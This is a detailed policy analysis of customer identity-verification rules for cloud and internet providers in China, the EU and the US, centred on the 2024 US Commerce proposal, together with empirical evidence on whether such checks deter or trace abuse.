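An account that passes a real-name check may still be used by someone else, because the registered person can sell it or rent it out. Under China's 2022 fraud law, nobody may illegally sell, rent out or lend a phone card, bank account or internet account, help someone else pass a real-name check, or open an account in another person's name. Offenders can be fined up to ten times their illegal profits, or up to 200,000 yuan if they made little or nothing. Serious cases can also bring up to 15 days in detention.

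The law also bans machines that hold many SIM cards at once and platforms that receive text-message codes in bulk. Both help a buyer get past the phone check without owning a phone number.

These bans suggest that there was a market in identities, and the Ministry of Public Security says it still exists. On 31 January 2026 the ministry published a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, *网络犯罪防治法* (2026). In an explanatory note, it describes criminals using large numbers of "black" phone cards, accounts, lines and devices, and a supply chain in which different groups provide materials, technical support, advertising and payment services. The ministry says that punishing individual cases after the fact is not enough to contain this.

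The note gives no figures and does not discuss cloud accounts separately, so it is not evidence of how often criminals rent servers under borrowed names. The ministry was also asking for more power, which gave it a reason to make the problem look serious. Still, the admission is awkward for the department that leads police work against online fraud, and it came three years after the fraud law took effect. That makes it good evidence that registering real names has not ended the trade in them.

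To deal with borrowed accounts, the draft would require providers to verify periodically that the person using an account is the one who registered it. They would have to check more often in places and periods with high levels of cybercrime, and whenever they saw unusual activity on an account. They would have to restrict, suspend or close accounts that failed. This might catch somebody who rents another person's account for months, but a hacker who needs a server for an afternoon could be gone before the next check, unless the provider noticed unusual activity first.

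Hosting customers would also have to register the address where any equipment is installed and the intended scope of use, which is similar to the purpose field in India's rules. Another article would ban anyone from knowingly supplying criminals with cloud services or with "算力归集和租赁", the pooling and leasing of computing power. The ban has no threshold for large AI projects. Providers that failed to verify identities would face fines of up to 5 million yuan, the same maximum as in the fraud law.

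Nie (2026) argues in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* that the bill would extend real-name registration to the infrastructure of the internet and in effect end technical anonymity. The 2022 law already covers servers and cloud services, however, so the repeated checks and the restrictions on privacy tools are a bigger change. The bill would also require network operators to give the police technical interfaces and help with decryption. In *China* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls the bill a significant threat to human rights that goes far beyond legitimate concerns about crime. Because China punishes political speech, the police could use an identity register to find dissidents as well as fraudsters.

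In mid-2026, NPC Observer, which tracks Chinese legislation, still listed the *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* as planned and not yet enacted.

### The European Union

The European Union has a comparable rule for domain names. Article 28 of its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires member states to make domain registries and registrars collect accurate registration data, including the registrant's name, email address and telephone number. Registries and registrars must also have procedures to verify the data and must answer lawful requests for it within 72 hours. The directive's preamble suggests verifying at least one means of contact, which could mean only confirming an email address. NIS2 also covers cloud providers, but it requires them to secure their systems and report incidents, not to identify their customers. No other EU law in force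 in 2026 appears to impose a general duty to verify cloud customers' identities, and probably none of the proposals pending that year would.

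## The US customer identification rule proposed in 2024

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department published the draft rule that Executive Order 13984 had called for three years earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers through a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a set of written procedures like those US banks already have, and to ensure that foreign resellers of their services do the same. It would also require them to report foreign customers who train large AI models, a provision that came from President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Commerce accepted comments until 29 April 2024 but has not issued a final rule, so no provider has had to comply.

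The document has a preamble, in which Commerce explains its intentions, and the rule text, which would have legal force. The two conflict on several points, including whose details a provider must collect.

### Services and companies covered

The rule text keeps the order's definition of IaaS, under which the customer must be able to run software that is "not predefined". The definition includes "managed" services, where the provider does some of the configuration or maintenance.

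In the preamble, Commerce interprets this definition very broadly, to include every service whose customers pay for access to hardware they do not control. Its examples are proxy services, content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites on servers close to visitors), and domain name resolution (which finds the IP address behind a web address). The rule does not cover domain name registration, because registrars do not supply computing resources.

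The examples do not fit the definition well. A typical proxy customer sends traffic through the provider's software and cannot install an operating system. Read literally, the preamble might even cover web-based email, because its users do not control the hardware either. Some commenters asked Commerce in 2021 to exclude finished software products, but the proposal does not clearly do so. Commerce has a good reason to cover proxies, since hackers hide behind them, but it would probably need to change the definition to ensure they are covered.

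The proposed rule treats US resellers as providers and requires them to have a customer identification program (CIP). A company that only resells may adopt its supplier's CIP if the supplier agrees, which saves a small firm from writing its own. The Commerce Department decided against a full exemption for small firms because attackers could then rent from those firms.

The proposed rule excludes foreign subsidiaries, as commenters had requested. A foreign branch is legally part of the American company and has to comply, but a separately incorporated subsidiary does not. A provider could therefore sign up European customers through an Irish subsidiary that has no duty of its own to check them. If the subsidiary resells its parent's capacity, it might count as a foreign reseller and need a CIP, but the proposal does not discuss this case.

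### What providers would collect

Under the proposal, a CIP must cover most of the details that Executive Order 13984 listed: name, street address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and a dated log of the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account. It must also cover where the customer will use the service. A corporate customer must give every name it has used, its place of incorporation and its beneficial owners.

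Commerce dropped one item, the national identification number, because it concluded from the comments that verifying these numbers would be too burdensome and not necessary to establish identity.

According to the preamble, providers would collect this information from all customers, including existing ones, but the rule text requires the full list only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For everyone else, the provider decides what to ask, as long as the answers give it a sound basis for telling whether the customer is a US person. So an American customer might have to supply everything on the list or only enough to show that they are American.

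The rule text also requires providers to obtain all of this before opening the account. That is impossible for the log of IP addresses, which does not exist until the customer starts using the service. Commerce presumably meant providers to keep the log afterwards, since it describes the addresses as part of "ongoing verification".

### Who must be verified

The rule would require providers to question every customer to determine who is foreign, but to verify the identities of foreign customers only. Verification is limited this way because Executive Order 13984 addresses foreign hacking and directs the Commerce Department to require checks on foreign persons. Location counts as well as nationality, so a Brazilian student living in Ohio is a US person but would become a foreign customer after returning to São Paulo.

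Even when a customer is an American company, providers must identify its beneficial owners and verify the identity of any who are foreign. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. If a German living in Berlin owns 30 percent of a start-up in Delaware, the start-up's cloud provider must verify that person's identity. This makes it harder for a foreign hacker to avoid the check by setting up an American shell company, provided the company names its real owner.

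The ownership threshold is the same as for US banks, but the control test covers everyone with substantial control instead of a single manager. In a firm with five equal partners, every partner who runs the business is therefore a beneficial owner. Commerce did not define substantial control and asked for comments on what it should mean.

The provider must also use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of any customer who claims to be American. This partly answers the objection that foreign hackers would pose as Americans, but it also weakens the promise that US customers need not be verified, because a cautious provider might end up checking everybody. In the preamble, Commerce asked whether the required information would be enough to tell foreign customers from others, which suggests that it was not sure.

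### The standard of proof

The provider must be able to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who each customer and beneficial owner is. Commerce took this standard from banking, along with the option of verifying identity through documents or other evidence. The provider must record which documents it accepts and how it checks that they are valid. Its procedures must suit its size, its products and the risks its customers present, so a company that sells cheap servers and accepts cryptocurrency as payment should check more carefully than one that serves only hospitals.

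The rule text is stricter than the bank rule on timing. A bank may verify a customer within a reasonable time after opening the account, but a cloud provider would have to verify the customer before opening one. Foreign customers would lose instant sign-up unless the provider could automate the check. However, the rule text also requires providers to set terms for customers who use an account while checks are pending, which makes no sense if every check must be finished before the account is opened. The preamble raises the question of whether to allow access before verification, so this was apparently still undecided.

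When verification fails, the provider follows its own written plan, as a bank does. The plan can include restricting the account or monitoring it more closely instead of closing it. The provider must also have a way to help honest customers who fail the check or whose details have been stolen. The proposal does not set a deadline for closing an unverified account, so two providers could treat the same customer differently.

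After sign-up, customers must tell the provider when they add a beneficial owner, and the provider must periodically confirm that its information is still accurate.

### Records and annual certification

Providers would have to keep customers' identifying details, a copy or description of any document they relied on, the results of other checks, and an explanation of how they resolved any important discrepancy. They would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, compared with five years for US banks and Indian cloud companies. Commerce judged two years long enough for investigators to obtain the records of a suspicious account. It also wanted providers to protect the records with measures such as encryption and to limit access to employees who need it.

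The provider would keep the customer files, and the police would have to request them. Commerce would instead receive a form describing how the provider verifies customers and detects malicious activity, how many customers it has and which foreign resellers it uses. The provider would also report how many foreign customers it had failed to verify. For each of these accounts, it would have to give the opening date, its plan for completing the check, the date it would close the account if the check failed, and how it would stop the customer from signing up again.

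The provider must renew this certification every year and confirm that it has reviewed its CIP, updated it for new products and threats, and recorded what happened each time it could not verify a customer. A new provider must file its first certification before it opens an account for any foreign customer.

Commerce did not plan to approve each CIP in advance, although it asked whether it should. It could demand a copy within ten days, order the provider to correct any faults, and request an audit. It would focus its own assessments on the companies it considered risky. This is more supervision than India's CERT-In directions provide for, since cloud companies there keep a customer register but do not have to certify it. Commerce could also learn from the forms how often verification fails, though not how often a false identity passes. Neither officials nor companies had given the failure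 rate to the White House's advisory committee in 2023.

### Foreign resellers

Most US regulation does not reach foreign resellers, so the proposal places requirements on their American suppliers. A supplier may start or continue doing business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller has a written CIP that meets the same standards for verification and records. The supplier must collect the reseller's yearly certification and submit it to Commerce, and must provide the reseller's CIP within ten days if Commerce requests it.

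If the supplier receives evidence that a reseller has no working CIP or is not making a good-faith effort to prevent abuse, the supplier must take steps to close the reseller's account and report any malicious activity. It must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of abuse. The rule takes its definition of "knowledge" from US export rules, which include awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding the facts.

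The preamble and the rule text differ on when the 30 days begin. Under the preamble, the supplier must end the relationship within 30 days of receiving the evidence. The rule text seems to give the reseller a chance to correct the fault first. The difference could matter a great deal to a reseller with thousands of honest customers, who would all lose their service if the supplier ended the relationship.

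Longer chains of resellers are also a problem. The preamble describes a foreign reseller as having an account with a US provider. On that reading, a second company that buys capacity from the foreign reseller and resells it would not count as a foreign reseller, and its customers might go unchecked. The definition in the rule text does not say whom the account must be with, so it could cover the second company too. But the US provider has no contract with that company and may not know it exists.

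### An owner who cannot be verified

Suppose a software company in Malaysia wants to rent ten servers from a reseller in Singapore, which buys its capacity from a provider in Virginia. Aminah owns 50 percent of the software company, Boris 30 percent and Chen 20 percent. Devi, a salaried director, runs it.

The reseller has to collect and verify the details because the software company is its customer. Aminah and Boris are beneficial owners because each holds at least 25 percent, and Devi is one because she has substantial control. Chen is not, unless he too has substantial control. The reseller confirms the company's registration and validates the passports of Aminah and Devi. Boris sends a scan of a passport that the reseller cannot validate, and his address turns out to belong to a mail-forwarding service.

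The reseller must form a reasonable belief about the identity of each beneficial owner, so verifying two of the three is not enough. Its Customer Identification Program (CIP) might require it to ask Boris for other evidence and refuse the account if he has none. If Commerce allowed access during checks, the reseller could instead open a restricted account, perhaps with one server and close monitoring, and set a date for closing it. In either case, it must record the problem and its response. If the account is still open when the yearly certification is due, the reseller reports it to the Virginia provider, which passes the report to Commerce.

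Now suppose the reseller ignores the problem and rents out all ten servers. The provider may not notice, because it has no direct contact with Boris. A few months later, the FBI traces an attack to one of the servers and asks who rented it. The reseller admits that it never finished the check, which gives the provider evidence that the reseller is not following its CIP. The provider must start closing the reseller's account, and if it knows the reseller has not corrected the problem, it must end the relationship within 30 days. If it keeps selling to the reseller, the provider itself breaks the rule.

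If Boris had persuaded a cousin with a genuine passport to hold the shares for him, the check would have failed in the same way a bank's would. The proposal requires reasonable due diligence but does not explain how a reseller should find out that a company has left its real owner off the list.

### Exemptions for companies that fight abuse

A provider could avoid the CIP requirements by showing that it has another good way of preventing abuse. It would have to set up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" and ask the Secretary of Commerce to approve it. The proposal sets no time limit for the Secretary's decision.

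The alternative programme requires the provider to look for "red flags", which are signs of possible malicious activity. They include suspicious identity documents, unusual account behaviour and complaints from victims or the police. The provider must respond to these signs, for example by contacting the customer, accepting only trusted forms of payment, suspending the account or notifying the police. Senior managers must approve and oversee the programme, and the provider must keep it up to date.

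Commerce would also consider whether the provider voluntarily helps investigators and whether it belongs to a consortium for sharing threat data. NSTAC, the White House's advisory committee, had recommended a similar approach four months earlier, but Commerce proposed to introduce the identity checks and the exemption together instead of testing the alternative first.

The exemption could leave most foreign cloud accounts outside the new identity check. Bureau of Industry and Security analysts note that four large providers dominate the market, and these companies are probably the best placed to build an approved programme. If all four obtained exemptions, abuse could still fall if monitoring works better than checking identities, but investigators would not get the uniform customer records that the order was meant to provide.

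A provider's exemption would not automatically cover its foreign resellers. Each reseller would need a separate finding, and the provider would have to report every year on exempt resellers' programmes. Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time. Exempt companies would still have to report foreign AI training.

### Special measures and penalties

The proposal sets out a procedure for the special measures that Executive Order 13984 allows against foreign persons and countries. Commerce could open an investigation on its own initiative or after a tip from another agency or a cloud provider. The Secretary would then consult other departments and publish an unclassified explanation of the decision. A measure would last up to 365 days, and the Secretary could extend it by publishing a finding that it was still necessary. Two congressional committees would have to be told within ten days of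 a decision.

The proposal is unclear about how soon a measure would take effect. According to the preamble, it would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the rule text, the Secretary imposes it immediately, but providers have 180 days before they must act. That delay could make a measure of little use against a hacker, who can change servers in an afternoon, but a measure against a country or an established reseller could still be useful.

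The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the order, sets the penalties. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. The maximum would be $250,000 or more for a violation involving a five-dollar server, and $96 million for one involving a $48 million order of AI chips. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

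Violations would include having no CIP, failing to submit a required certification, lying to Commerce, and continuing to deal with a foreign reseller that has no CIP. Honest mistakes would be more likely to lead to civil penalties than criminal ones. Before imposing a civil penalty, Commerce would have to give the company notice and 30 days to contest it. A provider would not automatically be liable if a hacker fooled it, since the rule would require only a reasonable belief about a customer's identity.

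### The government's cost estimate

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure is a core group of IaaS providers. The upper figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers that the Census Bureau counted in 2020, because Commerce did not know how many of them sold IaaS, though it thought most did not.

The estimated cost ranges from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The two ends use different discount rates for one-off costs, but this makes little difference. At a rate of 7 percent, the Bureau of Industry and Security breaks the total down as follows:

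| Yearly cost to US companies | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing a CIP | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Teaching foreign resellers the rules | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Handling reports from resellers and on AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
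| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

In both columns, updating the written procedures costs more than checking customers, because Commerce assumed very few customers. It expected each firm to open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed a check. Each check would take an operations manager about 20 minutes and cost $39.

In the low estimate, 20 firms each check 100 new accounts a year, or 2,000 nationwide. That total is implausibly low for a market where foreign customers can sign up online in minutes. If one large provider opened a million foreign accounts a year, checking them at $39 each would cost it $39 million. A provider of that size would automate most of the work, so its cost per account might be much lower, but the estimate also omits the cost of building the software.

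All seven items are administrative costs to American companies. The table leaves out sales lost to foreign competitors and the cost to foreign resellers of running their own CIPs. Commerce could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat that information as confidential. It assumed that about half of US providers had at least one foreign reseller.

Commerce's estimate of the government's costs appears to contain an error. It gives a total of $409,200 for two officials each spending ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, but those figures multiply to $1,023,000. Neither sum is large, but the mistake adds to the impression that the calculation was rough.

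Commerce argued that attacks through cloud services do serious economic harm, but it did not estimate the rule's benefits because it said it lacked the data to calculate the savings. It therefore could not show numerically that the benefits exceeded even the low end of its cost estimates.

### Objections and the department's answers

Commerce received comments in 2021, before it drafted the rule, and again in 2024, on the proposal. It answered the 2021 comments in the proposal's preamble. An agency normally answers comments on a proposal when it issues the final rule, so the 2024 objections have had no formal reply. Many of them repeat objections from 2021, however, and the preamble shows how Commerce was inclined to respond.

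Commenters in the first round were more supportive than the later debate suggests. They generally favored checking the identity of all prospective customers, and many wanted broad record-keeping duties. Many also wanted the rule to give police better access to domain name registrars' records, which had become harder to obtain since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Commerce did not do this because it left domain registration out of the rule.

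Critics of the proposed rule in 2024 included privacy advocates, the i2Coalition (a trade association for internet infrastructure companies) and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Between them, they raised four main problems: easy evasion, cost, lost foreign business and conflict with data-protection law. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supports the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argues that the proposed measures would not work.

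Some commenters warned in 2021 that skilled hackers would get past any identity check. Commerce reports this view in the preamble but does not rebut it there. Its best answer is in the rule text, which would require providers to check customers' claims to be American, identify the owners of companies and update their procedures every year. These steps would make crude disguises riskier, but they do not address NSTAC's points about stolen identities and hijacked accounts.

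Commerce made more concessions on cost. It let providers design their own checks, dropped national identification numbers from the required information, allowed US resellers to use a supplier's CIP and created the exemption. It also expected to give companies about a year to comply. Still, the annual forms and the supervision of foreign resellers would be new work even for a provider that already checks its customers carefully.

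Commenters in 2021 expected the threat of special measures to drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States. The Secretary would have to weigh competitive harm before imposing any, as the order requires. That protects American providers against a badly judged ban, but not against losing customers who dislike the questions at sign-up. Commerce had no estimate of these lost sales, so it could not show that they would be small.

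Commerce's reply on data protection is its weakest. The department maintained that the rule was consistent with international obligations, either because the information "is not protected" or because an exemption applied, but it did not say which information or which exemption. Under the GDPR, an individual's name, home address and email address are personal data, and IP addresses often are too. The regulation allows companies to process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one imposed by EU or member-state law, so an American rule would not be enough. A provider might be able to justify the checks as necessary to protect its services from abuse, but it would have to make that case itself, and a European regulator could disagree.

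Some outside experts supported the customer identification requirement. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it an important step "despite its limitations" in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They mainly doubted the AI reporting duty, which they wanted Commerce to delay until allied countries had adopted matching rules.

### Where the proposal stands

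The rule was still on the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of planned regulations in December 2024, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) shows. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the source of the AI reporting duty and of the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers. The rest of the proposal is based on Executive Order 13984. Since that order mentions "sub-lessees", Commerce might be able to keep some version of the reseller requirement, but it would have to rewrite the justification.

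The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*, published in the Federal Register on 14 August 2026, covers work planned from November 2025 to October 2026. The accompanying *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* lists three main upcoming actions for the Bureau of Industry and Security: new export rules for AI technology, a process for adding products to the copper tariffs, and looser export controls on drones. The cloud identity rule is not among them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a longer selection of the department's trade rules, does not include it under pending, completed or withdrawn rules either. Neither list is complete, so the omission does not prove that Commerce has dropped the proposal, but finishing it is evidently not a priority.

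## Whether identity checks stop abuse

The US Commerce Department did not estimate how much abuse its 2024 proposal would prevent, and cloud companies have published little that would help estimate it. Most of the measured evidence comes from other businesses required to identify their customers, such as domain name registries and agents who set up companies. If a business actually checks identities, this might deter criminals from signing up or help investigators trace them afterwards, but it might also just send them to another provider.

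### Do businesses ask for identification?

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested identity checks in a field experiment in about 2010 and 2011, reported in *Global Shell Games*. Posing as clients who wanted to buy a shell company, which exists on paper but has no real business, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, expects governments to be able to find any company's beneficial owner, but usually only the agent can collect the owner's proof of identity.

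The emails came from 21 fictitious consultants who wanted confidentiality and lower taxes, and asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the basic version, the consultant came from a low-risk country such as Norway. In others, he worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or held a passport associated with terrorism risk and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Some versions mentioned the FATF rule or its penalties, and one offered extra money for confidentiality.

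A reply met the standard if the agent asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the agents who replied, 48 percent were willing to do business on weaker evidence, including 22 percent who asked for no documents. The other 52 percent either asked for certified identification or refused the client. A follow-up paper, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022), by Findley, Gullo and colleagues, gives counts for a slightly smaller total of 7,146 emails. Based on those counts, about 25 percent of replies asked for certified identification and 27 percent turned the client away.

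Most emails got no reply, and some agents may have been ignoring clients they found suspicious. To test this, the researchers sent the agents who had not replied a harmless question about whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that too, so suspicion probably explains few of the missing replies.

The results for the international sample, which included only 63 US agents, were as follows:

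| Version of the email | No ID needed | Weaker ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Mentions FATF rule | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions FATF penalties | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra money | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
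| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

Agents were about as willing to sell an untraceable company to the apparently corrupt client as to the Norwegian one. They were more careful with the possible terrorist, but mainly in that they replied less often. Reminding agents of the rule made no difference, so ignorance was not the main problem. Offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified identification. A familiar enforcer seems to have mattered more than the rule itself. In a separate US sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, cut offers without any ID from 11.1 to 7.6 percent.

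A client would have to email about eight agents in a rich country to find one who needed no documents, but about 25 in a tax haven. No agent in Jersey, the Bahamas or the Cayman Islands offered to work without documents. The researchers credit the stricter checks to countries that license and inspect these agents, which the United States did not do. In the US sample of 1,722 agents, only 10 replies asked for certified identification.

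When Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, 10 percent of emails led to an offer without ID, compared with 8.7 percent the first time. The lists of agents differed, so this small rise may mean nothing, but a decade of stricter ownership rules had produced no visible improvement. In a related experiment, *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman found that banks also barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk company customers. The amount of money on offer made little difference either. One explanation is that banks follow fixed routines instead of judging each customer.

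These experiments measured what agents and banks asked for, not whether the documents would have been genuine or whether asking for them prevents crime. The results are a poor guide to the largest cloud companies, which can use sign-up software to ask every customer the same questions, but are more relevant to small resellers, especially those that no regulator inspects. The 2024 proposal would require foreign resellers to have written procedures, and the experiments suggest that many would not follow them unless somebody checked.

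### Deterring criminals at sign-up

Denmark has rare before-and-after data on identity checks. In November 2017, a study for DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk domain names, found 3,075 web shops that were probably scams, or 6.73 percent of all active .dk shops. They looked like ordinary shops but sold counterfeit goods. DIFO then tightened its identity checks, and by the end of March 2018 the number had fallen to 475, or 1.03 percent, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. After stricter checks on foreign customers, about 50 were left, or 0.12 percent, according to DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

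DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018) explains how the checks worked. Danish customers had to use NemID, the national digital identity. Foreign customers received a risk score, based partly on what the registry had learned from more than 2,000 seized domain names. Those who raised no concern needed no documents. Low-risk customers could use their domain name immediately but had to prove their identity within 30 days. High-risk customers had to prove theirs before the name would work.

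The fall was so large and fast that the checks probably caused much of it. But much of the effect may have come from removing existing customers rather than deterring new ones. DIFO removed 3,816 names because nobody had documented the holder's identity. That is more than the whole fall in suspected scam shops, although some of the names may have been harmless or never used. Police were also seizing .dk names through the courts, which would have reduced the count without any identity check. The study covered only one kind of abuse and did not measure phishing or malware.

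Few of the scammers seem to have tried to pass the identity check. DIFO mentions only four cases in which it rejected documents. A forgery good enough to pass would not appear in that count, but most people who lost their domain names apparently just didn't answer. This makes sense for a scammer with hundreds of disposable shops. A state-backed hacker who wants one particular server would have more reason to prepare a convincing identity.

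Abuse has stayed low, so the effect may have lasted. Punktum dk, the company that now runs the registry, says in *dk a secure domain* that it contacted 953 holders about suspected abuse in 2025, when there were about 1.3 million names. It also plans to cut the 30-day deadline to 10 days or less for names under suspicion. Even the shorter deadline would be too slow for many cloud attacks, but it may work against scam shops, which have to stay online long enough to find buyers.

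Evidence from other domain names also suggests that obstacles at sign-up deter some abuse. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) had only anecdotal evidence that criminals avoid registries with strict identity checks. In *INFERMAL* (2025), Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues analysed 14,474 domains that criminals had registered for phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords and other details. They counted these domains for each combination of registrar and domain ending, then used a regression to relate the counts to 14 features, such as price and payment methods.

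Registrars that confirmed an email address or phone number before the sale had 70 percent fewer phishing domains, other things being equal. Restrictions on who could register were associated with 63 percent fewer. Some of these restrictions involve identity documents, but others limit a domain to residents of a region or members of a profession. Phishing was about five times as common where customers could open accounts or register names automatically through software. Each dollar of discount was associated with a 49 percent increase in phishing.

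These are correlations, and some probably reflect other differences between registrars. For example, free security certificates were associated with 81 percent fewer phishing domains, although a free certificate should help a phisher. When Nosyk and colleagues compared malicious registrations with legitimate ones, restrictions reduced the odds that a domain was malicious by only 19 percent, which suggests that they also deterred many honest customers.

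Email and phone checks don't establish who a customer is. They probably work by making it tedious to open accounts in bulk. AWS sends new customers a phone code, so large cloud companies may already have most of this benefit. The value of an identity rule depends on how much verifying documents would add, which can't be estimated from the domain data.

One finding supports checking customers early. Registrars that took phishing sites down faster did not attract noticeably fewer of them, perhaps because an hour online is enough to steal some passwords. If cloud attackers behave the same way, quick suspension would limit the damage from each account without deterring attackers from opening another. This is relevant to the 2024 proposal's exemption for companies that fight abuse in other ways.

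### Moving abuse elsewhere

Abuse can fall at one provider while the total stays the same. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) measured this after China tightened the rules for .cn domain names on 14 December 2009. Spammers had been buying .cn names for one yuan (about 15 US cents) each with few documents. The registry began to require and check paper documents, and it restricted registrations by individuals.

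Spammers almost stopped registering new .cn names within days. By mid-January 2010, they were registering Russian .ru names as fast as they had once registered .cn names. They kept using old .cn names in their emails for about six weeks, apparently until their stock ran out, and then switched to .ru within a week. The total volume of spam did not change.

The minimum price of a .cn name rose to about 69 yuan around the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of the spam moved because of the identity check. The evidence that the spam moved is much better than the evidence on why. Spammers could also switch very easily, because one disposable domain name works about as well as another.

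Denmark may have seen some of the same movement. Danish telecoms companies block 3,578 domain names under court orders, and Punktum dk reports that only seven of them end in .dk, while 1,009 end in .com. Criminals can therefore reach Danes without a .dk domain name. But the comparison understates abuse of .dk names, because Danish courts can have them seized or suspended and so have less need to order a block. The figures also don't show whether the sellers of counterfeits moved to .com or gave up.

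A hacker who needs one small server can probably switch providers almost as easily as a spammer can switch domain names. A cluster of thousands of AI chips is harder to replace because few companies have one to rent, although Chinese firms have found such capacity abroad. Displacement is therefore a more serious objection to using identity checks against ordinary hacking than to using them to oversee large AI projects. Even when hackers do move, this may help American investigators and victims somewhat if the new servers are slower, less reliable or easier to block.

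### Hijacked accounts

Criminals do not have to open an account if they can take over somebody else's. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) analyses break-ins from the second half of 2025. In incidents that Google's security teams handled across major cloud platforms and hosted software, 83 percent began with what the company calls identity issues. These include:

- phishing by phone, email or other means (31 percent)
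- stolen credentials, such as passwords and access keys (21 percent)
- a compromised outside company that the victim trusted (21 percent)
- malicious insiders (7 percent)
- tampered software from a supplier (3 percent)

"Identity" here means the ability to log in as a user, which has little to do with whether the provider knows the customer's legal name. In one case, attackers used AWS access keys that had probably leaked in 2022. A passport check at sign-up would not have stopped them, because the account belonged to a genuine customer.

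On Google's own cloud, weak or missing credentials accounted for 27.2 percent of break-ins, down from 47.1 percent in the first half of the year. The share caused by flaws in software that customers had installed rose from 2.9 to 44.5 percent. An identity check at sign-up would miss both kinds of break-in. In some cases, intruders were using customers' machines to mine cryptocurrency within about 48 hours of a flaw becoming public.

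The figures cover only break-ins at customers' accounts, so they leave out hackers who rent a server under a false name and attack somebody else. They therefore don't show that identity checks miss 83 percent of cloud abuse. The intruders went after the victim's data in 73 percent of cases. They used the victim's cloud services to support other attacks, for example by hosting phishing pages or sending fraudulent text messages, in only 5 percent.

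Google Cloud shows that hijacking customers' accounts is a practical alternative to opening new ones, but it doesn't show how often attackers choose it. If identity checks made false accounts harder to open, more attackers might hijack existing ones, which would harm honest customers with weak passwords or old software.

### False documents and complicit hosts

A criminal who signs up may be able to pass the check with forged or stolen papers. In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks that criminals had used generative AI to alter or create identity documents. Reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023, and some criminals had opened accounts with the forged documents, even though banks have far more experience with identity checks than most cloud companies. Banks can only report the forgeries they notice, so the share that gets through can't be estimated from these reports.

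Stolen identities can also fool employers, who normally learn more about a new recruit than a cloud provider learns about somebody renting a server. Google Cloud describes North Korean workers who used stolen identities to get jobs at foreign companies, which suggests that remote document checks can be fooled too. However, this was a well-organised state operation, and most spammers would not go to so much trouble.

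Other criminals rent from "bulletproof" hosts such as Funnull Technology, which the US Treasury sanctioned in May 2025. The Treasury linked Funnull to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites that victims reported to the FBI, with more than $200 million in reported American losses. Funnull also supplied designs for the sites and helped customers move their sites to new addresses when legitimate providers tried to take them down.

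Requiring Funnull to identify its customers would have achieved little, because it was working with them. The cloud companies that sold Funnull IP addresses were better placed to stop it, but only if they noticed the complaints about those addresses and cut Funnull off. Once a company is sanctioned, providers need to know their customers' names to recognise it, though it could still try to buy through a new front company.

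### Tracing attackers afterwards

There is less evidence on tracing than on deterrence. The shell-company experiment shows mainly what happens when nobody keeps records. In earlier work, an agent told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given". Police can't get a customer's identity from such an agent, whatever their legal powers. But the experiment does not show how often police find the right person when an agent has kept a passport copy.

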